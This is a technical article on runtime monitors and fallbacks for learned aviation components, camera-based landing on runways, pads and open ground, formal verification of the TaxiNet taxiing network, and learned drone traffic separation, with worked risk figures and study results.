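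The check can't detect errors that are consistent with one another. If every corner shifts in the same way, the estimates can match a runway seen from a slightly different position, and the total stays small. Valentin and colleagues point out that the check weakens as the errors at different corners become more correlated, and fails completely when they are perfectly correlated.

An air taxi company could use the same technique for a landing pad if it knows the exact locations of at least four markings. It would have to train the network on pads and measure the false alarms and missed errors again. A drone landing in an unmarked field has no known points to compare, so it could not use this check.

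### Adding up the risk

A monitor can fail to raise an alarm, and a fallback can fail after a correct alarm. A false alarm also creates a risk, because the aircraft switches to the fallback when nothing was wrong. Together these give

failure rate = errors missed + errors caught but fallback fails + false alarms after which the fallback fails

Suppose a learned component makes 0.001 dangerous errors an hour, and its monitor detects 99 per cent of them but raises 0.01 false alarms an hour. The system's safety then depends heavily on the fallback.

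| Fallback fails | Errors missed, per hour | Errors caught, fallback fails | False alarms, fallback fails | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 uses | 0.00001 | 0.0000099 | 0.0001 | about 0.00012 |
| Once in 10,000 uses | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 | about 0.000011 |

Without a monitor, the rate would be 0.001. With the same network and monitor, the weaker fallback makes the component about eight times safer and the stronger one makes it about 90 times safer.

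False alarms cause more than 80 per cent of the failures with the weaker fallback. If a more sensitive monitor caught 99.9 per cent of errors but raised ten times as many false alarms, the total would rise to about 0.001 with the weaker fallback, no better than having no monitor, and stay at about 0.000011 with the stronger one. ASTM therefore advises designers to choose a trigger threshold with an acceptable false alarm rate and to write that rate into the specification.

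The sum assumes that the fallback is equally likely to fail whatever caused the alarm. But fog might obscure a landing camera's view and also prevent the pilot, who is the fallback, from seeing the pad. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, recommend that conditions that disable the watched component should not also disable the monitor. The same should apply to the fallback, and a company should measure how often the fallback fails in the conditions that trigger alarms.

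### Fallbacks for a drone, an air taxi and a traffic service

A small drone over empty ground can land where it is or open a parachute, which may damage the drone but is unlikely to hurt anyone. DLR's cargo drone project ALAADy, described by Nagarajan and colleagues, uses this kind of fallback. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the monitor ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area.

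Even the weaker fallback in the table may be enough for such a drone. It leaves about one failure every 8,300 hours. If one failure in 1,000 kills someone on the ground, that is about 0.12 deaths per million hours, well below SORA's limit of one.

Over a city, the same parachute could drop the drone onto a busy road. Even when it works, it no longer makes the flight safe, so the operator needs a new estimate of how often the fallback fails.

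An air taxi over a city has passengers on board and few places to land. A parachute alone would not meet EASA's enhanced category, which requires a landing at a suitable site. The failure limit is also much stricter, at one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even if the fallback never failed, the 0.00001 missed errors an hour would be 10,000 times that limit. To meet it, the monitor could miss only one error in a million. To show this by testing, a company would have to collect about 3 million independent errors and find that the monitor caught them all.

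Adding a second monitor that also misses one error in 100 would reduce the missed errors to one in 10,000 if the two monitors were independent, which is still 100 times too many. Two monitors that use the same camera picture would probably miss some of the same errors, so the real benefit would be smaller. The air taxi therefore needs either a component that makes fewer errors or an independent source of position, as well as a very reliable fallback. If false alarms remained at 0.01 an hour, the fallback could fail at most once in 10 million uses.

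For early air taxis, the fallback may be the pilot using simpler controls. In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) studied this for NASA and the FAA, using a concept aircraft from Uber's air taxi programme. Highly automated software flies the aircraft while a monitor checks whether it is about to breach its safety limits. If necessary, the system switches to less automated controls. The monitor and the simpler controls get a high assurance level, and the automated software gets a low one.

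This fallback depends on pilots with a lot of experience in vertical flight. Peterson and colleagues expect companies to use the early years to improve the automation, then hire pilots with minimal training. These pilots might not be able to fly the aircraft with the simpler controls, so a company could lose its fallback by changing its hiring policy, even if the aircraft and software stayed the same.

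ASTM wrote its practice for drones but says it may also apply to crewed aircraft and aviation ground systems. A traffic service is a harder case because the aircraft are still in the air after it is switched off. If a learned component that separates aircraft fails, they may already be on converging paths. Telling them all to land could send them to the same few pads, and human controllers may not be able to handle the denser traffic that the software made possible.

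A false alarm in the service also affects many aircraft at once. If 200 aircraft each carry out a fallback procedure that fails once in 10,000 uses, there is about a 2 per cent chance that at least one procedure fails. At 0.01 false alarms an hour, false alarms alone would lead to about 0.0002 failures an hour, 200 times the figure for a single aircraft with the same fallback. A service could instead gradually widen the spacing between aircraft and stop new departures, but it would need another working method of separation until the traffic thins out.

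### Whether a monitor makes it unnecessary to verify the model

Some engineers hope to avoid the hardest problem with learned components by using runtime assurance. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that the learned part may still behave unexpectedly, but that the architecture prevents this from affecting safety. ASTM presents its runtime assurance practice as an alternative to assuring a function during design, and one of its examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight.

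Runtime assurance could also reduce the work of updating software. Peterson and colleagues counted 848 software assurance activities with it and 880 without it, a reduction of under 4 per cent. They expect the main benefit later, when a company revises the automated software and can leave the more strictly assured monitor and fallback unchanged.

The case for a monitor is strongest when ordinary instruments can measure the limit it enforces, such as the flight-zone boundary that Ramos Silva and Burke's server enforced on every language model. The quality of the model still matters, because the fallback can fail. If a poor network made one error an hour and the monitor caught every one, a fallback that failed once in 100 uses would produce a failure every 100 hours on average.

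According to Neogi, Young and Dill (2022), the benefit of runtime assurance depends on whether engineers can specify the safety property clearly, keep the monitor independent of the system it watches, show that the monitor checks the property correctly, and assure it by conventional means. Engineers can meet these conditions when the property is staying within a boundary. They are much harder to meet when the property is "the camera has found the right pad", because the monitor may have no other source for the pad's location. A monitor that compares pictures may itself contain a neural network, which raises the original verification problem again.

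Brat and Pai state that a function monitored by runtime assurance must still be assured itself. ASTM also warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed function. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which the FAA published in June, examines runtime assurance and contingency management as ways to reduce risk. It calls for new AI-specific standards and certification processes and for more research on real-time monitoring. Paul and colleagues leave open how to define an abnormal picture and how to detect a model's failures reliably in flight.

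Monitors also depend on the conditions engineers set them up for. Brat and Pai recommend verifying that the operating conditions assumed for both the monitor and the fallback match the real ones. Suppose a company moves its landing detector from airfields to a city, where unfamiliar buildings raise the monitor's false alarm rate from 0.01 to one an hour. If the fallback fails once in 100 uses, false alarms alone would cause 0.01 failures an hour. If the detector still made 0.001 dangerous errors an hour, the aircraft would be ten times safer without the monitor.

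The company could raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor would then miss more real errors. To find out how many, the company would have to test the detector in the city and collect pictures that the detector gets wrong.

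## Camera-based landing on runways, landing pads and open ground

An aeroplane approaching a runway, an air taxi descending to a marked pad and a drone forced to land on farmland can all use a camera to find where to land. Engineers use some of the same networks for these tasks. But a field lacks a runway's surveyed corners and standard markings, so it isn't obvious how much of the work on runways helps with landing on pads and open ground.

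### From picture to steering

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a processing chain for runway landings, taken from Daedalean. A network draws a box around the runway, and software crops the picture to that box. The system then finds the runway's corners and the position in the same way as Valentin and colleagues' system, and the flight controls use the result to steer.

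| Step | Output | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Box around the runway | No box, or a box around a taxiway or the wrong parallel runway |
| Corners | Four points in the picture | A point several pixels off, or a corner lost in the crop |
| Position | Where the aircraft is and which way it points | An error in metres or degrees larger than the approach allows |
| Control | Steering commands | A late or excessive correction that takes the aircraft off its path |

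A small error in the picture can become a large one in the air. The LARD 2.0 pictures are 1,024 pixels wide and cover an angle of 60 degrees, so for a runway straight ahead

distance ≈ 887 × runway width / width in pixels

From 6,000 metres away, a runway 45 metres wide covers only about 6.7 pixels. If the network measures it as one pixel too narrow, the formula overestimates the aircraft's distance by a kilometre. From 280 metres, the runway covers 142 pixels, and the same mistake adds 2 metres. The full calculation uses all four corners and is more accurate, but a requirement of "within one pixel" still allows very different position errors along the approach. Valentin and colleagues add that the calculation becomes sensitive to small corner errors again at low altitude.

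The estimated position also depends on a map. Bougacha and colleagues found that an open database of the world's runway corners was usually wrong by a few metres, and sometimes by more after a runway had been repainted. If the map puts all four corners 5 metres too far left, the estimated position will be off by about 5 metres. A monitor that checks whether the corners fit one another would not detect this error.

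### Runway pictures, synthetic and real

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) says one reason for wanting such a system is that a single pilot may not be able to handle every task during landing. No public runway pictures were available, so the project first had to create some. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting dataset. Its training set has 14,433 synthetic pictures, made with Google Earth, of 32 runways at 16 airports. Its test set has 2,221 synthetic pictures from 40 airports and 103 frames from videos of real landings at 36 airports. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of real pictures as 1,800, so the set has probably grown.

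Ducoffe and colleagues published no accuracy results, but they defined two useful tests. One is to find runways at airports absent from the training data, and the other is to train on synthetic pictures and find the same runways in real footage. Their main task covers only clear daylight and fully visible runways. Even so, the real frames differ from the synthetic ones in scenery, and runways tend to sit slightly lower and further right in them, apparently because of where the cameras were in the cockpit.

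LARD 2.0 is much larger, with about 110,000 synthetic images from 260 airports. Three virtual globes based on satellite images and two flight simulators generated them. About half the airports are for training and half for testing. Bougacha and colleagues trained 11 detectors that differed only in which of the five programs had generated their training images.

The detector trained only on the X-Plane simulator did well on X-Plane pictures and poorly on pictures from every other source. Training on Google Earth alone gave the best single-source detector, and training on all five sources gave the best average performance. The test airports were new to every detector, so the X-Plane detector's drop in performance came from the way the programs draw runways, not from the new airports. A company that tests on unseen airports in the simulator it trained on could easily miss this weakness. The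 study did not test any detector on real pictures.

The team also excluded images with heavily degraded or missing markings, treating these defects as faults in the satellite images. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but real runways also have worn paint, and an operator would want to know how the detector handles it.

### Reading the scores

These studies score detectors by average precision, which rewards finding runways and penalises false boxes. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box (the shared area divided by the combined area) reaches a threshold. If a distant runway fills a box of 10 by 10 pixels and the detector places the box one pixel to the side, the overlap is 90/110, or 0.82, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 0.85.

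The score therefore depends heavily on the threshold. One LARD 2.0 detector scored 97 out of 100 at a threshold of 0.5 and 70 when the researchers averaged over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, though neither score is a probability of landing safely.

A detector's score also depends on which runways it is supposed to find. The test pictures contained 53,610 runways for which the aircraft was inside the permitted approach cone, and 8,178 for which it was just outside. A detector trained only on the first kind found 4,632 of the second. One trained on both found 7,808, but its averaged score on the strict task, which counts only the first kind, was 63 rather than 70 because the extra detections counted as false alarms. An aircraft drifting out of the cone needs those detections, but they may mislead an aircraft beside a parallel runway, and the score doesn't show which matters more. Bougacha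 and colleagues propose a more lenient metric that counts whichever set of just-outside runways gives the detector its best score. This metric helps in comparing detectors, but it is too lenient to use as safety evidence.

### How much accuracy real pictures and darkness cost

Chigot and colleagues, of Airbus and the University of Toulouse, tested detectors on two sets of real pictures, 200 taken by day and 200 at night, from eight airports that appeared in no training set. For training, they had 1,000 real daytime pictures from 19 US airports and generated 10,000 synthetic ones of 199 airports with X-Plane 12. None of the detectors had trained on a real night picture. In the table, half of the synthetic pictures show night.

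| Training pictures | Score by day | Score by night | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 15.2 | 43.4 |
| Synthetic only | 57.6 | 43.2 | 14.3 |
| Real and synthetic, mixed | 66.8 | 43.4 | 23.4 |
| Real and synthetic, with features aligned | 67.5 | 43.8 | 23.8 |

In the last row, the network was also trained to represent real and synthetic runways in similar ways. Its scores differed from those of simple mixing by less than one point, which is too little to rank the two methods on 200 pictures. The synthetic night pictures had a much clearer benefit, nearly tripling the night score, though night remained far harder than day.

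Training on synthetic pictures alone worked about as well by day as training on real ones alone, but it used ten times as many pictures from ten times as many airports, so the result doesn't show that one synthetic picture is as useful as one real picture. In LARD 2.0, by contrast, training on X-Plane alone transferred badly to other simulators. The two results don't contradict each other, because the detectors and pictures differed, but they suggest that the drop in performance between simulators is a poor guide to the drop on real footage.

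The labels on the real images add some uncertainty, because software placed them using GPS positions and some may be wrong. Eight airports is also a small sample, because pictures from the same airport look much alike.

None of these runway studies reports a detector's scores at both its training airports and new ones. They show how detectors perform at new airports, but not how much their accuracy drops there.

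### Landing pads

Kawamura, Dolph and colleagues explain in *Simulated Vision-based Approach and Landing System for Advanced Air Mobility* why air taxis can't simply use existing landing aids. The beams that guide aeroplanes down are narrow and don't allow other approach angles, and GPS works less well among buildings.

Rasul, Tasnim and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Data Augmentation and Training for Perception DNN in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, tested camera-based landing with YOLOv8, a detector that Bougacha and colleagues also used on runways. They trained it on overhead Google Earth pictures of helipads, drawn from a set of about 4,000, then ran it in a simulated air taxi with a downward-facing camera. A landing counted as successful if the aircraft ended within 4 metres of the pad's centre horizontally and within 1 metre vertically. The study trained on photographs and tested on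 synthetic pictures, the reverse of the usual order.

The first version landed successfully in five of ten daytime trials. The researchers then searched for better training settings by varying the size and brightness of the pictures over 30 rounds, and reached seven out of ten. A search like this can find an apparent improvement by luck. If all 30 settings had a true success rate of 50 per cent, there would be a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one would score seven or more out of ten. Confirming the gain would take many more landings with the chosen settings.

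Settings that had worked well by day produced no successful landings in ten attempts at night. If the true success rate had still been 70 per cent, ten failures in a row would have had a probability of about six in a million, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The researchers then looked for settings that worked in all conditions. With the resulting detector, seven of ten landings succeeded by day, seven of ten at night, and five of ten on a rainy night.

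Bansal, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System*, got better results with a similar detector. They simulated a small tiltrotor drone, standing in for an air taxi, landing on a rooftop. For each of five scenarios, a program used ten simulated flights to calculate a region meant to contain all possible flights, with a statistical guarantee rather than a strict proof. In all five, the region ended on the pad and touched no obstacle.

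The conditions were easier, however. In the camera scenario with a clear path, flights began no more than 5 metres to the side of the pad in each direction, compared with up to 40 metres in Rasul and colleagues' trials. The system had the height of the pad and the position of every obstacle in advance. The researchers also removed a few flights in which the simulated drone became unstable, which they blamed on the simulator. When another aircraft hovered in the way, they chose starting points that sent every flight around the same side, because a single region covering both sides would have included the hovering aircraft.

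Several projects combine the camera with other sensors. *Vision-aided Sensing Pipeline with AI-based vertiport detection for Precision Navigation* (Miccio, Veneruso and colleagues, 2026) feeds camera and satellite positions into a Kalman filter, which weighs each measurement against a prediction from motion sensors. Veneruso's method checks the camera's measurements before the filter uses them. Using a filter changes what counts as a failure, because it can keep estimating the aircraft's position when the camera briefly loses the pad, but a steady error may slowly make that estimate drift.

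Flight testing remains limited. *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* (2023) reports a flight between two vertiports in which positions estimated from visual markers stayed within metres of the reference track. *Development and Testing for Perception Based Autonomous Landing of a Long-Range QuadPlane* (2025) notes that most camera-based vertical landings have used small multirotors rather than long-range winged drones.

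Neither Rasul and colleagues nor Bansal and colleagues tested a detector on both known and unseen pads, or on matching real and synthetic pictures. Rasul and colleagues split their photographs at random, whereas the runway researchers kept whole airports apart. The losses in the runway table therefore have no equivalent for pads.

### Open ground in an emergency

Open ground doesn't have the corners of a runway or landing pad for a network to find, so a network can instead label each part of the picture as grass, road, water, building or person. Software then looks for a patch of suitable ground that is large enough, flat enough and within reach. Some earlier systems judged a site by depth variance, which is how much the measured distance to the ground varies across it. That can reveal a ditch, but it may not rule out a calm pond or an empty road, because both can look flat.

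Landings on open ground can fail in other ways. The network may label a pond as grass, the software may choose a patch with a wire across it, or the drone may not have enough battery to reach the site. Even if every earlier step has worked, someone may walk onto the site during the descent.

The useful measure of such a system is how often the sites it chooses are safe. Counting correctly labelled pixels would be a bad test. From a height of 60 metres, the camera in the earlier example would show a standing person as roughly 55 pixels out of a million, so a network that labelled the person as grass would lose only about 0.005 percentage points of accuracy.

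That measure depends heavily on the place, even if the network doesn't get worse. Suppose the network accepts 99 per cent of safe patches and 1 per cent of dangerous ones.

| Place | Safe patches in 100 | Dangerous share of accepted patches |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 80 | 0.25% |
| City | 1 | 50% |

Half of the patches the network accepts over the city are dangerous because so few patches there are safe. Chigot, Rasul, Bougacha and their colleagues did not test their detectors on open ground, so their scores do not measure performance on this task.

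### TaxiNet and the artificial camera

Most of these studies test the steps of the chain separately or fly a limited number of simulated landings. Researchers have gone further with TaxiNet, a network that helps an aeroplane follow the centreline while taxiing. It takes pictures from a camera on the wing and estimates the aeroplane's distance from the centreline and the angle of its nose. A simple rule then sets the steering angle in degrees:

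steering = −0.74 × distance − 0.44 × angle

If the aeroplane is 5 metres to the right of the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the rule steers 3.7 degrees to the left. If TaxiNet's estimate of this distance is off by 1 metre, the steering is off by 0.74 degrees.

Because ranges of pixel values can't describe what the camera might see, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a second network, which draws the picture for a given position:

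1. They trained this image generator on 10,000 simulated pictures of a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Its inputs are the aeroplane's distance and angle, plus two numbers for other variation, such as where the dashes of the centreline fall.
2. They connected the generator to TaxiNet, which gave them one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.
3. They divided the distances and angles into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a solver found the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated picture could cause.
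4. They used these steering ranges in a reachability analysis that moved from cell to cell.

The analysis proved that the aeroplane stays on the runway from any starting distance if it points roughly the right way. It also reaches a region near the centreline within 16 seconds. The analysis was inconclusive for starts near the edge with the nose pointing outwards.

The proof that the aeroplane stays on the runway shows only that it stays within 10 metres of the centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet as staying within 1.5 metres at all times, so the proof doesn't show that TaxiNet meets it.

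### What the generator leaves out

Katz, Corso and colleagues acknowledge that the proof holds only for pictures the generator can produce. One generator they tried produced only pictures of the gaps between the centreline dashes, so a proof using it could have been mathematically correct but left out much of the runway. They rejected that generator after measuring how far each training picture was from the nearest picture it could produce.

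That check compares the generator with simulated pictures, so it can't detect differences between the simulator and a real runway. The proof also doesn't cover other weather, other times of day or camera noise. The researchers narrowed the range of the two extra inputs by a fifth because the generator drew faulty pictures near the limits. This hardly changed their measure of coverage, but it shows how much the meaning of "every picture" depends on choices made during the analysis.

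*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents an improved version of the earlier generator. Its extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so engineers can compare the conditions a proof covers with the written operating conditions. For taxiing, a generator about the same size as the earlier one had a 21 per cent lower pixel error on simulated pictures it had not trained on.

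Akinwande and colleagues' new proofs concern a car that has to brake for an obstacle. With an older generator that produces greyscale images, their method settled all 10,000 cells, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in 3,464. With their own generator, which produces colour images, it had settled 8,175. A larger network judged distances more than twice as accurately as a smaller one but was harder to verify. In about ten hours of computing, the method verified only 10 cells with the larger network, compared with 120 with the smaller one. The researchers state that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the real camera.

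Applying this to landing would be much harder. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the taxiing work shrank colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16. In a picture 16 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, a runway 6,000 metres away would be a tenth of a pixel across. Landing also involves six quantities for position and orientation instead of two. Dividing each into 128 parts, as for taxiing, would make over 4 trillion cells.

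### How the three landings differ

| | Aeroplane, runway | Air taxi, pad | Drone, open ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known geometry | Corner positions, once corrected | Size and position, if someone has surveyed the pad | None |
| Markings | Standard | Present, but helipads vary | None |
| Approach | About 3 degrees, along the runway | Steep or vertical, from several directions | Often vertical, from wherever the trouble began |
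| Light at night | Runway lights | Pad lights among city lights | Often none |
| Obstacles | Few close to the runway | Buildings and other aircraft | People, animals, vehicles, wires |
| Second attempt | Usually possible | Possible while the battery lasts | Perhaps impossible |

The last row affects how good the detector has to be. An aeroplane that loses sight of the runway can usually climb away, so a missed detection may only delay the landing. A false detection is worse because the aircraft may continue towards the wrong place. For a drone with a minute of battery left, rejecting every site is also a failure. A second attempt is less helpful if the cause of the first failure hasn't changed. For example, an aircraft that returns from the same direction a few minutes later faces the sun at nearly the same angle.

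### What carried over

The development process transfers easily, as Cima and colleagues found when they moved from landing guidance to traffic detection. YOLOv8 works on both runways and helipads, though it needs new training images. The corner calculation can work on a pad with surveyed markings, but not in a field, which has none.

Some requirements can keep the same form, such as a limit on position error in metres or on the time without a position estimate, but the limits must be set for the new aircraft and site. Bounding-box overlap is a usable metric for runways and pads but not for choosing a field. The share of safe landings suits all three, although measuring it takes many more than ten trials.

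In two studies, one on runways and one on landing pads, detectors trained for daylight failed badly at night, and including night conditions in training helped. That is a good reason to test any new landing detector at night. The results don't predict how much performance a new detector would lose, because one study scored bounding boxes on real images and the other counted simulated landings. None of the studies here measured the same detector on runways, pads and open ground, so they don't show how much performance a detector loses when moved from one to another.

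Neophytides (2026), in *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development*, lists tests under changed conditions among what AI needs before adoption in air mobility. A first test for landing pads does not have to be large, since Chigot and colleagues learned a good deal from 400 real pictures of eight airports. Bard, Jaffe and colleagues at NASA have begun to publish real approach and landing recordings from a small drone and a crewed helicopter, which stand in for future aircraft. If such recordings covered enough pads, researchers could keep whole sites out of training and measure how much accuracy a pad detector loses at a new site.

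## Learned traffic management and many aircraft at once

A company can test a landing camera by flying one aircraft to one pad many times, but a traffic service has no single vehicle to test. Two drones can each follow their instructions exactly and still collide if those instructions, which may come from different organisations, conflict. One provider might clear a delivery drone, another might clear a drone that crosses its path, and an air traffic controller might then close part of the area to let a rescue helicopter through. Even if all three do their jobs correctly, the drones can be left with too little room.

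### Three layers of separation

Plans for U-space and UTM keep drones apart in three layers, and each layer deals with the conflicts that remain after the one before.

| Layer | When it acts | What it does | Possible learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Before take-off | Changes or refuses flight plans that overlap in space and time | Forecasts of demand and delays |
| Tactical separation | Minutes ahead, in flight | Changes a drone's speed, height or course | Network that chooses the change |
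| Detect and avoid | The last minute or less | Makes the drone swerve, climb or descend | Camera detector, compressed advice tables |

Suppose two delivery routes cross, and the plans put the drones at the crossing two minutes apart. The planning layer accepts both flights. A headwind then delays the first drone by two minutes, so the tactical layer slows the second. If that command doesn't get through, the second drone has to detect the first and turn away.

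A better component in one layer can make more work for the next layer. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second and leaves a minute late is 900 metres behind its plan, so planners leave a margin around each flight. With good delay forecasts, they could narrow the margins and fit in more drones. But when a forecast was wrong, the tactical layer would have to resolve the resulting conflict in denser traffic.

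The first two layers also depend on drones sharing their position and intentions. Panov (2025), in *Autonomous UAV Operations in U-space*, calls these cooperative drones and develops a way to calculate a safe distance from an uncooperative one when only its general type is known. The distance has to allow for a fast drone of that type. If an unknown drone might fly at 30 metres per second towards one flying at 20, the gap between them could shrink by 500 metres in ten seconds.

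### How interactions grow

A group of *n* aircraft contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 aircraft form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950. If every pair is equally likely to come into conflict, 100 aircraft will have 110 times as many conflicts as 10, or 11 times as many per aircraft.

Solving one conflict can also cause another. A drone that slows down to let a second one pass may block a third behind it. If each solved conflict causes *k* new ones on average, and *k* is below 1, every original conflict leads to a total of

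1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

conflicts. In a fixed area, *k* should rise with the number of aircraft, because a manoeuvring drone has more neighbours to get in the way of. Suppose it rises by 0.005 for each aircraft:

| Aircraft | Pairs | *k* | Conflicts for each original one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 180 | 16,110 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1 | No limit |

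When the number of aircraft rises from 100 to 180, the number of pairs roughly triples, but the number of conflicts rises 16-fold. A team that tested this system with 100 aircraft would see a manageable number of conflicts and little sign of this sharp rise. The written operating conditions of any traffic component should therefore include the number of aircraft and the route layout, which also affects *k*.

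Conflicts can also spread beyond the area that a team tests. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air traffic controllers, describes air traffic management as many sectors and aerodromes whose traffic flows interact and change over time. A network that keeps its sector safe by delaying aircraft at the entrance may move the conflicts into an adjacent sector.

### Training at one density and testing at another

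Much of the research on learned tactical separation uses reinforcement learning. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Brittain, Yang and Wei, 2020) proposed giving every aircraft a copy of one network, so that traffic could grow beyond what a human controller can track. In later studies in the same line of research, each copy receives data on its own aircraft and its neighbours, then slows the aircraft, holds its speed or speeds it up. During training, the network is penalised when aircraft come too close.

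In *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021) trained such a network on one simple layout of high-altitude routes, with a new aircraft every three to six minutes. They then tested it on three more complicated layouts, B, C and D, with lighter and heavier traffic. The scores are the average number of aircraft per run that crossed the sector without coming within 3 nautical miles of another.

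| Layout | Light traffic (every 6–10 min) | As in training (3–6 min) | Heavy traffic (2.6–3 min) | Heavy, with safety module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 27.4 | 24.6 | 22.6 | 26.4 |
| C | 28.0 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 29.2 |
| D | 26.2 | 23.5 | 20.9 | 24.4 |

Heavier traffic lowered the score on every layout, but the loss was much larger on C (27 per cent) than on B (8 per cent). A company that measured the loss only on B would have badly underestimated it on C.

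The safety module works without retraining. It makes five slightly altered copies of the situation, runs each through the network five times with randomly chosen parts switched off, and takes a majority vote. The module more than made up the loss on all three layouts. If each run had 30 aircraft, as the best scores suggest, more than five per run still came too close to another aircraft on layout D. Guo and colleagues gave no score for the training layout, so their results show the effect of density but not how much worse the network performed on a new layout.

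In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, Aziz and Wei (2026) trained networks on more varied traffic. Two routes crossed at a different angle in each run, with up to 20 aircraft whose preferred speeds ranged from 60 to 120 knots. For their best network, the table shows the total time pairs of aircraft spent within 5 nautical miles of each other, in seconds per run.

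| Layout | Up to 5 aircraft at once | 6 to 10 | 11 or more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crossing routes (training) | 119 | 1,120 | 4,060 | 1,016 |
| Three routes merging (new) | 0.5 | 13 | 79 | 30 |
| Merge followed by a crossing (new) | 0 | 37 | 215 | 97 |

On a fourth layout, with randomly drawn routes and at most ten aircraft, the average was 1,569 seconds. Near collisions, in which aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, occurred on average no more than once in 200 runs on every layout.

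The network did far better on two new layouts than on the one it had trained on, but this doesn't show that changing layouts improved it. Every aircraft on those two layouts preferred 110 knots, so fast aircraft weren't catching up with slow ones. The random routes were harder, partly because the network controls only speed and can't steer an aircraft around a conflict. To measure how much changing layouts hurt performance, researchers would have to train a second network on the new layout and compare the two there.

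The time aircraft spent too close together rose 34-fold between the lightest and heaviest traffic, even though the layout was familiar and training had included heavy traffic. Near collisions did not rise for this network, but for an older design that Aziz and Wei tested for comparison, they rose from 0.008 to 0.337 per run. Evidence about how one network handles heavier traffic therefore doesn't apply to another, even when both train on the same routes.

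More varied training seems to help. In the air taxi study *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), the performance gap between training and unseen scenarios became negligible once the network had trained on 10 or 15 scenarios. The unseen scenarios varied demand and departure times in the same way as the training ones, so the result is good evidence that the network could handle another busy day, but weaker evidence that it could handle another city.

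### Two companies in the same airspace

All the aircraft in those experiments ran the same software. Competing delivery companies won't share theirs, so *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated two companies with ten drones each over Frisco, near Dallas. The first company's drones were faster and could detect others from further away. Each company trained its own network, at the same time and in the same traffic as the other. The researchers also wrote fixed rules for comparison. They counted a near collision whenever two drones came within 100 metres of each other.

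| Software of the two companies | Near collisions per run, same company | Near collisions per run, different companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and rules | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Network and network | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Network and rules | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Replacing the rules with networks removed 90 per cent of the near collisions within each company but only 40 per cent of those between companies. When both companies flew the faster drones, the reductions were 83 and 13 per cent. Some of the remaining conflicts between companies were due to the routes, because at both merging points one company's route joined the other's. But the routes were the same when both companies used rules, so the networks seem to have learned to coordinate much better with copies of themselves than with the other company's drones.

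A network paired with rules performed best. One plausible reason is that the rules stayed the same throughout training, so the network could adapt to them, whereas two networks that train together keep changing each other's task.

The absolute number of near collisions is still high. Twenty drones flew a combined total of roughly 2.7 hours per run, so two networks had about one near collision every 12 flight hours. The researchers deliberately made the routes congested, but they removed both drones from the simulation after each near collision, so the count excludes any further conflicts those drones would have caused.

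The two networks had trained together for 2,500 runs before the test, so the result applies to that pair. A real company would update its software on its own schedule, and its drones would meet those of a third company that its network had never trained with. Researchers could test whether the result holds with unfamiliar partners by training several pairs separately and then swapping partners. Until they do, a company's safety evidence depends on which version of the software its competitor is flying.

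Sharifi and colleagues also see bias against the company with the weaker drones, because it took about 24 per cent longer to complete its flights when both companies used networks. However, its drones had a top speed a third lower, and the delay was almost as large when both companies used rules. A fairer measure would compare each company's flight times with those its drones achieve in an empty sky.

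### Learned tools in conventional air traffic control

Controllers of conventional traffic have begun to use machine learning, mostly for predictions that a person then acts on. The Dutch air traffic control organisation has a planning tool with two learned models, according to *Predictive models to reduce delays at Air Traffic Control the Netherlands* by Xomnia, which helped develop the tool. *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* (Corry, 2026) describes a November 2026 meeting where several organisations reported on moving learned tools from simulation into live operations, and where certification was still a major hurdle.

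EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, offers COAST, a machine learning service that helps controllers space landing aircraft. It uses a concept from SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management. A model predicts how fast each aircraft will fly on its final approach, and software uses the predicted speed to calculate the space needed between arrivals (SESAR Joint Undertaking, *Enhanced optimised runway delivery for arrivals (eORD) with machine learning*).

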